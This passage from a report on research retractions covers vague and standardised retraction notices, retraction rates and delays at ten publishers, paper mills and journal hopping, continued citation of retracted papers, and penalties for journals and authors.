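| IEEE conferences | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Often only that there was misconduct |

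The two Elsevier journals give the most usable information. In notices for *Science of the Total Environment*, Elsevier specified the associate editor's tie to the authors, such as "an ongoing collaboration on a co-publication". Anyone can check this detail about a particular paper against the publication record, and readers can still conclude that the study may be sound.

Frontiers and Hindawi gave less information but admitted the limits of what they knew. If a publisher has not established whether the authors took part, an employer should not treat its notice as a finding against them. In most of these batches, a reader cannot tell whether anybody examined the data. "No specific fault" could mean that the publisher checked the data and found no problems, but it more probably means that the publisher did not check.

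### How often notices lack a reason

Researchers complained about uninformative notices long before batches became common. Wager and Williams (2011) examined 312 retractions from 1988 to 2008 in the medical index Medline and found no clear reason given for 5 percent of them. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) reviewed 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and concluded that incomplete or misleading notices had led earlier researchers to underestimate fraud. Moylan and Kowalczuk (2016) could not tell from eight notices, or 6 percent of their sample, who had retracted the paper.

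A 2018 study by Decullier and Maisonneuve, included in the reading list for COPE's guidelines, reports improvement in what notices contain. But these studies mostly describe papers retracted singly, and in Wager and Williams's sample, authors had issued 63 percent of the retractions. Authors usually know what went wrong with a paper they retract, but a publisher that retracts a batch may know only what went wrong with the review.

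The biggest gap in retraction notices today is at IEEE. In the data that Oppenlaender downloaded in February 2026, 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions, or 94 percent, carry the code for a notice with limited or no information. Nearly all of these are conference papers. IEEE's standard notice for such papers states that an expert committee found a violation of IEEE's publication principles, which cover several kinds of misconduct, but does not specify which kind the authors committed.

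The code for misconduct appears on 4,432 of IEEE's retractions. The two codes together add up to far more than IEEE's 10,094 retractions, so at least 3,864 carry both. Readers of those notices learn that someone committed misconduct, but almost nothing about what it was. The authors face the full stigma of misconduct, while readers still don't know whether to distrust the measurements or only the wording.

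This gap also makes publishers hard to compare. Oppenlaender describes IEEE's reasons as among the most diverse of the ten publishers. But IEEE has the second-highest score, 0.54, on the study's own measure of concentration, which runs from near 0 for evenly spread reasons to 1 for a single reason. IEEE's reasons look concentrated because misconduct dominates the few given in its notices, so neither description helps much in understanding why IEEE's papers were unsound.

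Access is a smaller problem. Across the ten publishers, about 1,100 retractions, or 2.4 percent, are behind a paywall. IEEE accounts for more than half of these, and 5.8 percent of its own retractions are paywalled. Wiley is next, at 4.5 percent. Hindawi, PLOS and the Association for Computing Machinery have none. COPE and NISO want every notice to be free, and publishers could fix this quickly, since they earn little from selling them.

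COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch in 2025 that sometimes a notice "will just say this paper has been retracted". COPE had already been asking for years that notices state the reasons for a retraction, so a lack of guidance is unlikely to explain why some leave them out.

### Why notices are vague

Fear of defamation claims partly explains what retraction notices leave out. In England, for example, a publisher facing such a claim generally has to prove that what it printed was true, and it is much easier to prove a loss of confidence in a paper than to prove that the paper was bought. COPE consulted a council member with legal expertise on several points of its 2025 guidelines. NISO notes that a publisher may need a university's consent before mentioning a finding of misconduct.

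This explains why publishers rarely accuse anyone in notices, but not why they give so little other information. A publisher can state from its own records that two reports had identical wording, or that the editor had published with an author, without accusing the authors. Elsevier disclosed that an editor had published with an author in at least 50 notices.

Authors also dispute the wording. NISO expects publishers to make reasonable efforts to show them the notice in advance, and a paper with five authors can bring five sets of objections. A notice that blames nobody gives them less to object to, but it can also hurt those who did nothing wrong, because colleagues who infer misconduct will suspect all five.

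Publishers' most plausible excuse for using similar notices across a large batch is the number of papers. The 242 papers that Wiley's *International Wound Journal* retracted in the first months of 2025 all have notices with similar text about manipulated peer review. Writing individual explanations takes time, but perhaps less than it seems. If each took an hour (an invented figure), one person could have written explanations for Sage's 1,561 papers in a little under a year, and that investigation lasted more than a year.

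Hindawi could have tailored its retraction notices even faster, because its assessors' questionnaires already recorded which of the six kinds of evidence applied to each paper. Software could have printed only the relevant lines in each notice, but Hindawi listed all six kinds in every notice.

A publisher may also withhold its detection methods so that paper mills don't learn to evade them, as COPE advises for letters to authors. That is a reason to leave out the exact signs of a mill, such as a shared email pattern, but a weak reason to leave out an image that anyone can already see in two papers.

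A notice can also be vague because the publisher knows little. A publisher that investigated only the reviewers has nothing to report about the data. A plain statement that nobody checked the data would then help readers more than a phrase like "concerns about the integrity of the research process", which could mean almost anything.

### For and against standard wording

Standard wording lets a publisher act quickly, because its lawyers have to approve the text only once and it can issue notices for hundreds of unreliable papers on the same day. It is also fairer in one respect. If editors wrote every notice freely, they might write a harsh one for an unknown author and a gentle one for a well-connected author, even when both papers had the same fake reviewer. Identical phrases also make the whole group easier to find by searching.

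The main objection to retraction notices is that readers cannot tell from them whether the data were false or only the peer review was tainted. *Tumor Biology*, a cancer journal, has one of the highest retraction rates in biomedicine, and many of its retractions resulted from fake peer review, according to *Assessment of retracted papers, and their retraction notices, from a cancer journal* (Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets, 2023). A laboratory that has built an experiment on a retracted paper should stop relying on it in either case. If the data were invented, the laboratory should probably drop the idea as well, but if only the review was fake, the original experiment may be worth repeating.

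Some critics want notices to assign blame. Teixeira da Silva and Vuong (2021) argue that notices must include a "clear indication of fault and responsibility". This would help innocent co-authors if the publisher knew who was at fault, but with a batch of papers it often does not, and Frontiers would have had to guess. Assigning blame also fits badly with COPE's principle that retraction is not a punishment. It seems better for notices to describe what happened to the paper and state what is still unknown about who was responsible.

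Publishers can adapt retraction notices to individual papers without writing a long one for each. Sage used five different notices for its batch of 209 papers, depending on what it had found. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) offers a form on which an editor ticks who is retracting the paper and why, and adds details in a free text box. EASE says the summary at the end of the form serves as the notice. A publisher could fill in the boxes once for a whole batch and use the free text for the one or two facts that differ from paper to paper. It would then treat authors equally by answering the same questions about every paper, even if the answers differ.

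### A vague notice rewritten

The two notices below are an illustration. The journal, the paper and all the people are invented. The first uses the stock phrases:

> Following an investigation, the publisher has identified indicators of third-party involvement and one or more concerns about the peer review process. The publisher has therefore lost confidence in this article and has retracted it.

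The second notice follows COPE's and NISO's guidance. It avoids accusing the authors, and the journal could support each statement about the review from its own records. The publisher would also add "RETRACTED:" to the paper's title, watermark the PDF and link the paper and the notice to each other.

> RETRACTION OF: Low-cost soil sensors and wheat yield. A. Example, B. Sample and C. Specimen. *Journal of Invented Agronomy*, volume 12 (2024), article 345. The editor-in-chief retracts this article with the publisher's support. It is one of 38 articles from the same special issue affected by systematic and coordinated manipulation of the publication process. The full list is attached. The journal accepted the article on the advice of two reviewers. One review was sent under a researcher's name from an email address that was not hers, and she has confirmed that she did not write it. The other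 is almost identical to reviews of six other articles in the issue. The journal has not examined the data and does not know whether the results are correct. Because no independent expert is known to have assessed the article, readers should not rely on it. The journal does not know whether the authors were aware of the manipulation. They declined its offer of a new review. A. Example disagrees with the retraction, B. Sample agrees, and C. Specimen did not reply. D. Instance, who agreed to be named, alerted the journal to irrelevant citations in the special issue on 3 March 2026. The journal published this notice on 9 November 2026.

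## How much is retracted, how late, and whether the papers stop being used

Even clear and honest notices cover only the papers that publishers decide to retract. Publishers differ greatly in how often they retract papers and how long they take. Many retracted papers are still cited, often by authors who never saw the notice.

### Retraction rates at ten publishers

Oppenlaender counted retractions at ten publishers from 1997 to February 2026 and divided each publisher's count by its total output. Hindawi retracted 3.2 percent of its papers, about 80 times Elsevier's rate. The delay in the table is the median time from publication to retraction.

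| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.77 | 651 |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 758 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.21 | 940 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 189 |
| Sage | 1,217 | 5.46 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 |

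A low retraction rate can mean that a publisher has few bad papers or that it retracts few of them. In an invented example, one publisher has 10 bad papers in every 10,000, another has 200, and each retracts eight. Both have a rate of 8 per 10,000, but the first has retracted 80 percent of its bad papers and the second 4 percent.

The subjects a publisher covers also affect its retraction rate. Zhou and colleagues found 3.5 retractions per 10,000 papers in physics and 34 in electrical engineering, electronics and computer science. The rate can be far higher in narrow topics, such as "AI-enhanced learning", where it is almost 297 times the average, or about 35 percent of the topic's papers. That figure is probably a poor guide to honest research on teaching with AI, because the index behind it groups papers by their citations, and paper mill products that cite one another can end up as a topic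 of their own.

The true retraction rate for IOS Press must be a good deal lower than reported. In Oppenlaender's data, authors in China contributed to about 0.1 percent of its 57,794 publications but 63 percent of its retractions, which would mean that IOS Press retracted more than 1,000 of their papers after publishing fewer than 100. The totals came from the search engine Dimensions, which probably now lists most of the company's journal articles under Sage, its new owner. Only 4,032 of the publications listed under IOS Press are journal articles, and the rest are book chapters.

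Even a year of mass retractions barely changes the retraction rate of a publisher as large as Elsevier. The five batches from 2026 described in earlier sections total about 490 papers, which would raise the rate across Elsevier's 15.7 million publications by 0.3 per 10,000.

Ranking journals by their number of retractions can also mislead. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* ranks *PLOS ONE* first, with 2,191 entries, but that total combines 1,095 retracted articles with 1,096 notices. The *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*, where many papers share a notice, has more retracted articles.

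Retraction counts also leave out milder actions such as expressions of concern, which make up 27 percent of Sage's entries in the Retraction Watch Database and 15 percent of PLOS's, but only 0.2 percent of Hindawi's.

Retracted papers are rarely reinstated. The database lists 98 reinstatements at the ten publishers, 86 of them at Elsevier and none at Hindawi. If 1 percent of Hindawi's retractions were mistakes, about 115 papers would deserve reinstatement. Hindawi's white paper describes no way to appeal, so it is more likely that wronged authors had no way to challenge the decision than that the procedure was almost perfectly accurate.

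### A test with papers advertised for sale

The share of papers a publisher has retracted from a list of suspect papers compiled by outsiders is a better test than the overall retraction rate. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, compiled such a list for IEEE. They collected more than 4,000 offers of publication from over 200 social media channels, then used software and human judgment to match the advertised titles to papers in IEEE's conference proceedings. They found 1,720 such papers in 286 proceedings. In the worst-affected proceedings, they made up 23.5 percent of the papers.

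Brainard (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* that the advertisements openly sold places on the author list, some for as little as $64, and gives a higher count of published papers, more than 2,000. By August 2026, IEEE had retracted 66 of them, less than 4 percent on either count, and was considering more screening software and closer oversight of its conference contractors.

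An advertisement is good evidence that somebody sold the authorship, but not that the results are false. IEEE also had only a few months to look at this list. Still, IEEE has the fourth-highest retraction rate of the ten publishers, and it had said in Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at ‘systemic issues’* (2023) that its measures caught almost all substandard submissions. A publisher can evidently have a fairly high retraction rate and still miss a great deal.

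### ACM and its private archive

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, has a retraction rate of 5.65 per 10,000 publications, which looks ordinary only because of one incident in 2021, when it retracted two conference proceedings for compromised peer review. That incident accounts for 98.3 percent of its 354 retractions. Without it, six retractions remain among 626,110 publications, or about 0.1 per 10,000, which is about one-fortieth of Elsevier's rate. ACM's digital library opened in 1997, but its first recorded retraction dates from 2020, and it has none for plagiarism, misconduct or duplicated images.

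Oppenlaender considers three explanations. ACM may have less misconduct, it may be worse at finding it, or its policy may exclude cases other publishers would retract. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", whereas COPE asks for clear evidence. Oppenlaender thinks the policy is the best explanation, because even a publisher that waits for complaints should have found some plagiarism in more than two decades.

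Oppenlaender's argument relies partly on a comparison with IEEE, which covers similar subjects and also publishes mainly conference papers. The comparison adds little, because IEEE's reasons for retraction are less diverse than Oppenlaender believes.

Poor detection deserves more weight than Oppenlaender gives it. Oppenlaender presumes that the 2021 incident was hard to overlook, but ACM overlooked it until the leaders of another conference sent a tip. According to Retraction Watch's *More than 300 at once* (2022), ACM had published the proceedings of a meeting that had almost the same name as an IEEE conference, the same dates and venue, and many of the same authors.

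Outside evidence also counts against the idea that ACM simply has cleaner papers. In January 2023 the software engineer Solal Pirelli wrote a blog post about signs of citation manipulation in dozens of proceedings from conferences held under ACM's auspices. ACM cannot have retracted many of those papers by February 2026, since it had so few retractions outside the 2021 batch. The chair of most of the conferences sued Pirelli for defamation. An appeals court has now overturned his 2025 conviction, according to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs*. The defamation ruling does not decide whether ACM should retract any papers.

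Some of the missing cases may be in what ACM calls its "dark archive", a private archive of works it has removed from its library. Outsiders cannot find out which works are there or why. The Retraction Watch Database counts a removed paper as a retraction, but its curators depend on readers to spot papers that disappear without a notice (Retraction Watch, 2023). If ACM quietly removed a plagiarised paper, ACM's record would look cleaner and authors who had cited the paper might never find out. Oppenlaender suggests that ACM publish the titles, dates and reasons for all removals, which seems a modest request because ACM could still keep the texts private if they were libellous or invaded someone's privacy.

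### What the delays measure

PLOS has the longest median delay, 1,568 days (4.3 years), and a quarter of its retractions came more than seven years after publication. A long median delay can result from a search of old papers as well as from neglect. If a publisher has retracted 100 papers, each a year after publication, and then searches its archive and retracts 150 papers that are ten years old, its median delay rises from one year to ten. Without the search, the median would have stayed at one year.

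Hindawi's delays vary little because most of its retractions came from a single inquiry into recent special issues. Wiley already owned Hindawi when most of the retracted papers appeared. It bought the company in January 2021, the mass retractions began in autumn 2022, and three-quarters of Hindawi's retractions came within 621 days of publication. Oppenlaender misdates the purchase to January 2023, which would make it look as if a new owner was retracting papers published under the previous one.

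IEEE's median time to retraction, 41 days, would be remarkable for any publisher, but it is more likely the result of unreliable dates than of quick retraction. Oppenlaender takes it as proof that publishers can retract papers quickly on a large scale.

In Oppenlaender's data, 99.2 percent of IEEE's retractions came within a year of publication, and only about 80 took longer. This is hard to reconcile with IEEE's own account, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Tech society retracts 29 articles, ousts three editors* (2018). By then IEEE had retracted more than 7,300 conference papers, after staff noticed thousands of substandard abstracts in a catalogue that went back decades. Some of those abstracts may have been new when staff found them, but surely more than 80 were over a year old. More recently, IEEE took over a year just to attach expressions of concern to 15 papers from the Ethiopian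 conference of January 2024.

The recorded delays are probably short because IEEE puts retraction notices inside abstracts, where they may have no date of their own. Around 2015, Retraction Watch searched for the word "retraction" in the abstracts of two conferences held in May 2011 and got 1,281 results for one and 1,085 for the other. Anyone recording an undated notice has only the date IEEE put the paper online, typically some weeks after the conference. The short delays cannot result from the database curators' practice of using the date of discovery when they cannot find a notice's date, because that would make the delays longer.

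The same problem affects research that relies on these dates. Shepperd and Yousefi (2023), in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, found a median delay of 68 days, which they called surprisingly low, but more than half of the retractions they studied were IEEE's. IEEE is not the only publisher with missing dates. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* could not establish when journals had retracted 20 of 46 papers on Covid-19, and about half of those 20 were Elsevier's.

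### How fast suspected fraud is growing

Richardson and colleagues combined several lists of suspected paper mill products, including papers with tortured phrases, and estimated that the yearly number of such papers doubled every 1.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in six years.

| | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
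| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

If these trends continued for six years, the number of suspected paper-mill papers per retracted paper would rise to about 4.5 times its starting level.

The figure for retractions is fairly robust. Zhou and colleagues used different data and counted 140 retracted papers from 2000 and more than 11,700 from 2022. That is growth of 22.3 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.4 years.

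The figure for mill papers is much less certain. Richardson and colleagues concede that better detection alone could produce such a rise, and their lists contain only papers that sleuths and software can now detect. The trend also can't last, because if 3 percent of papers came from mills today and both mill papers and total papers kept growing at the same rates, mill papers would outnumber all papers within nine years.

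Richardson and colleagues have some evidence that some research areas have more fraud than others, and not just more scrutiny. They compared retractions and corrections in closely related areas of genetics. Journals corrected between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of papers in every area, which suggests that people re-examined them about equally often. But the retraction rate was only about 0.1 percent for CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing technique, and peaked at around 4 percent for research on microRNAs and cancer. Correction rates are an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because authors often report their own small errors, whereas an outsider usually has to expose fraud. The study also compares subjects, so it doesn't show whether fraud has grown over time.

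### What share of mill papers journals retract

Journals had retracted 8,589 of the 29,956 suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could trace, or 28.7 percent. They estimate from current trends that only about 25 percent will ever be retracted. That is lower than the present share, presumably because new suspected papers are accumulating faster than retractions. The estimate predates the large batches of retractions in 2025 and 2026, so it may be too low.

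Other estimates of the share retracted are much lower because they include papers that nobody has identified. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, cite an estimate of 400,000 mill papers and compare it with 56,000 papers that journals have retracted or corrected. The share would then be 14 percent, but 56,000 is close to the size of the whole Retraction Watch Database in early 2025, so it probably includes retractions for every cause.

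*Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Price, 2026) reports a narrower count by Michelle Cheng and two colleagues, who found 10,409 retractions up to 2024 that the database attributes to paper mills. This is 2.6 percent of the estimated 400,000 mill papers. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the true share is uncertain, but on any of these figures most mill papers are still in the literature without a warning.

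### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations but does not stop them. Shepperd and Yousefi describe an early medical study that found 733 citations to 82 papers after their retraction, only about 35 percent fewer than the papers would otherwise have received. A later study they cite looked at eight papers with manipulated data or images and found that 83 percent of their citations after retraction were positive and 5 percent were negative.

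Enago's *Why Retractions Don't Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, a blog post from an editing company, tracked 151 cited papers that journals had retracted in June 2025 for reasons such as invented data or faked peer review. After retraction, 46 of them received a total of 204 new citations. Only two of the 204 citing papers have since been retracted, so the citations did not come only from other fake papers.

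Many of the citing authors probably submitted their manuscripts before June 2025 and had no warning. The journals have less of an excuse, because a publisher can check a paper's references against the open Retraction Watch data on the day of publication without having to judge the science.

Some journals later remove retracted articles from the reference lists of papers that cited them. *IEEE Access* issued about 40 corrections to do this in autumn 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Engineering publisher pulled 57 papers in a day for peer review ‘irregularities’* (2024). These corrections stop readers from following a reference to a discredited paper. But if the citing paper's argument depended on that reference, deleting it leaves the argument weak and makes the weakness harder to see.

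### Retracted studies in systematic reviews

Citing a retracted paper in an introduction may do little harm. Pooling its results in a systematic review is more dangerous, because doctors rely on such reviews to choose treatments.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that three genuine trials of a drug each find an effect of 0, and a fabricated trial reports an effect of 0.5. Each result has a standard error of 0.1, so all four count equally and the average effect is 0.125. The standard error of that average is 0.1 divided by the square root of 4, or 0.05. The average is therefore 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. The fabricated trial has made an ineffective drug look effective, and removing it returns the average to 0.

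Shepperd and Yousefi found that reviews had cited about 30 percent of retracted papers in computer science. They also mention a pharmacology study that found systematic reviews had cited 283 of 1,396 retracted papers, or 20 percent. Both figures overstate the damage, because a review can cite a study without using its data, but a single retracted trial can also affect several reviews.

Reviewers may not know that a study has been retracted. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* attributes this to vague notices and inconsistent labels, and cites a study in which only 39 percent of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark. Databases also differ in which papers they list as retracted. When that article appeared, the Retraction Watch Database listed over 36,000 retractions and PubMed about 13,000. Many of the papers missing from PubMed were outside its scope,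 since it covers only biomedicine, but anyone who searches a single index still risks missing some retractions.

Software can now do part of this checking. Clarivate has linked its reference manager EndNote to the Retraction Watch data, so EndNote groups the retracted papers in a user's library and warns the user when one is inserted into a manuscript. Zotero and Papers have similar links. These warnings help while someone is writing, but somebody still has to reopen and recalculate a review that appeared five years before one of its trials was retracted.

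### Retracted findings in AI systems

Language models can spread retracted findings in a similar way. A model trained on a copy of a paper from before its retraction may repeat the findings without the warning. A model that searches the web can find the warning only if it opens a page or record that carries one. Many copies on personal websites and in archives do not carry a warning, and Shepperd and Yousefi often found several versions of a retracted paper online.

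Richardson and colleagues warned in 2025 that language models could not yet distinguish sound research from fraudulent research. Models have improved a great deal since, and a strong one may well notice implausible numbers or copied text. But reading a paper closely won't reveal that a journal has retracted it for fake peer review, because the fault is not in the text. The model has to look up the paper's status, as a careful person would. Because the Retraction Watch data are open, developers could build that check into any system that cites papers.

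### Penalties for journals

Indexes such as Web of Science and Scopus can delist a journal, or stop covering it. Many universities only give credit for papers in indexed journals, so authors quickly stop submitting to a journal that is dropped. The output of *Science of the Total Environment* collapsed after Web of Science delisted it, and few publishers could ignore such a loss. Honest authors may also lose credit for their papers in the journal.

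However, Richardson and colleagues found that Web of Science and Scopus each delist only around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. They estimate that around 10 percent of such papers will ever be in a delisted journal. Some indexes also keep a delisted journal's older papers, so a mill's past customers may lose nothing.

Publishers can also shut a journal or close it to new manuscripts, as Taylor & Francis did with *Bioengineered*. Claburn's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* reports that Wiley closed four Hindawi journals in May 2023 and another 19 a year later. Either step stops new fake papers in those journals, but paper mills can submit to others.

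### How a broker replaces its journals

When Scopus delisted journals that the broker ARDA (the Academic Research and Development Association) used, ARDA switched to new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping".

ARDA found new journals much faster than it lost old ones. It offered 188 journals between January 2018 and 2024, adding more than 25 a year on average. Of the journals it offered in 2020, Scopus delisted about three a year. Seventeen of the 188 were probably "hijacked", meaning a mill had taken complete control of a formerly legitimate journal.

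Editors at some of these journals almost certainly did not read what they accepted. A journal about HIV and AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts, and a special education journal published one on detecting malware. In the five journals that Richardson and colleagues examined most closely, 34 to 99 percent of articles were outside the journal's stated subject.

Delisting does have an effect, because ARDA would otherwise have had no reason to replace the delisted journals. But it harms the journal, while the broker continues to operate with a longer list than before. This is only one company, and it may have exaggerated its ability to guarantee publication. However, other journals that mills appear to target have also grown rapidly, which fits the same pattern. An index that delists journals one at a time is unlikely to stop a business that can replace them this easily.

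### Penalties for authors

Penalties for authors have the advantage of following the buyer from journal to journal. A publisher can impose them only on its own authors, while an employer or a government can do more. Oppenlaender found 5,661 authors with retractions at two or more of the ten publishers, so a ban at one publisher would have left them free to submit to the others.

Authors in China contributed to 65 percent of the retractions in Oppenlaender's data but only about 16.5 percent of the publications. The difference is largest where there have been mass retractions and much smaller at Elsevier, where they contributed to 33 percent of retractions and 18 percent of publications. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes a list of suspect journals to warn researchers, and in October 2026 Retraction Watch linked to a report that China was intensifying its crackdown on misconduct.

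A crackdown in one country could greatly reduce demand, but brokers also have customers elsewhere. In the five journals from ARDA's list, more than half of the papers whose authors' country Richardson and colleagues could identify came from India, Iraq or Indonesia. Most researchers with a retracted paper also have no earlier retraction that could serve as a warning. Of the 148,508 authors in Oppenlaender's data, 89 percent had only one retraction.

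Punishment alone may not deter people from buying papers. Suppose a bought paper earns its author a promotion worth *G* unless the journal retracts it, in which case the author suffers a loss *L* instead. With a 25 percent chance of retraction, the author's expected gain is 0.75*G* − 0.25*L*, which is positive if *L* is less than three times *G*. If journals retract only 2.6 percent of mill papers, *L* has to be about 37 times *G* to deter the author. If they retracted half, *L* would only have to be slightly larger than *G*.

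Delay weakens deterrence further. At seven of the ten publishers, the median time to retraction is more than a year and a half, and by then the author may already have the degree or the job. Universities could remove much of the temptation without catching anyone if they judged candidates on a few papers they must explain in person instead of on how many they have published.
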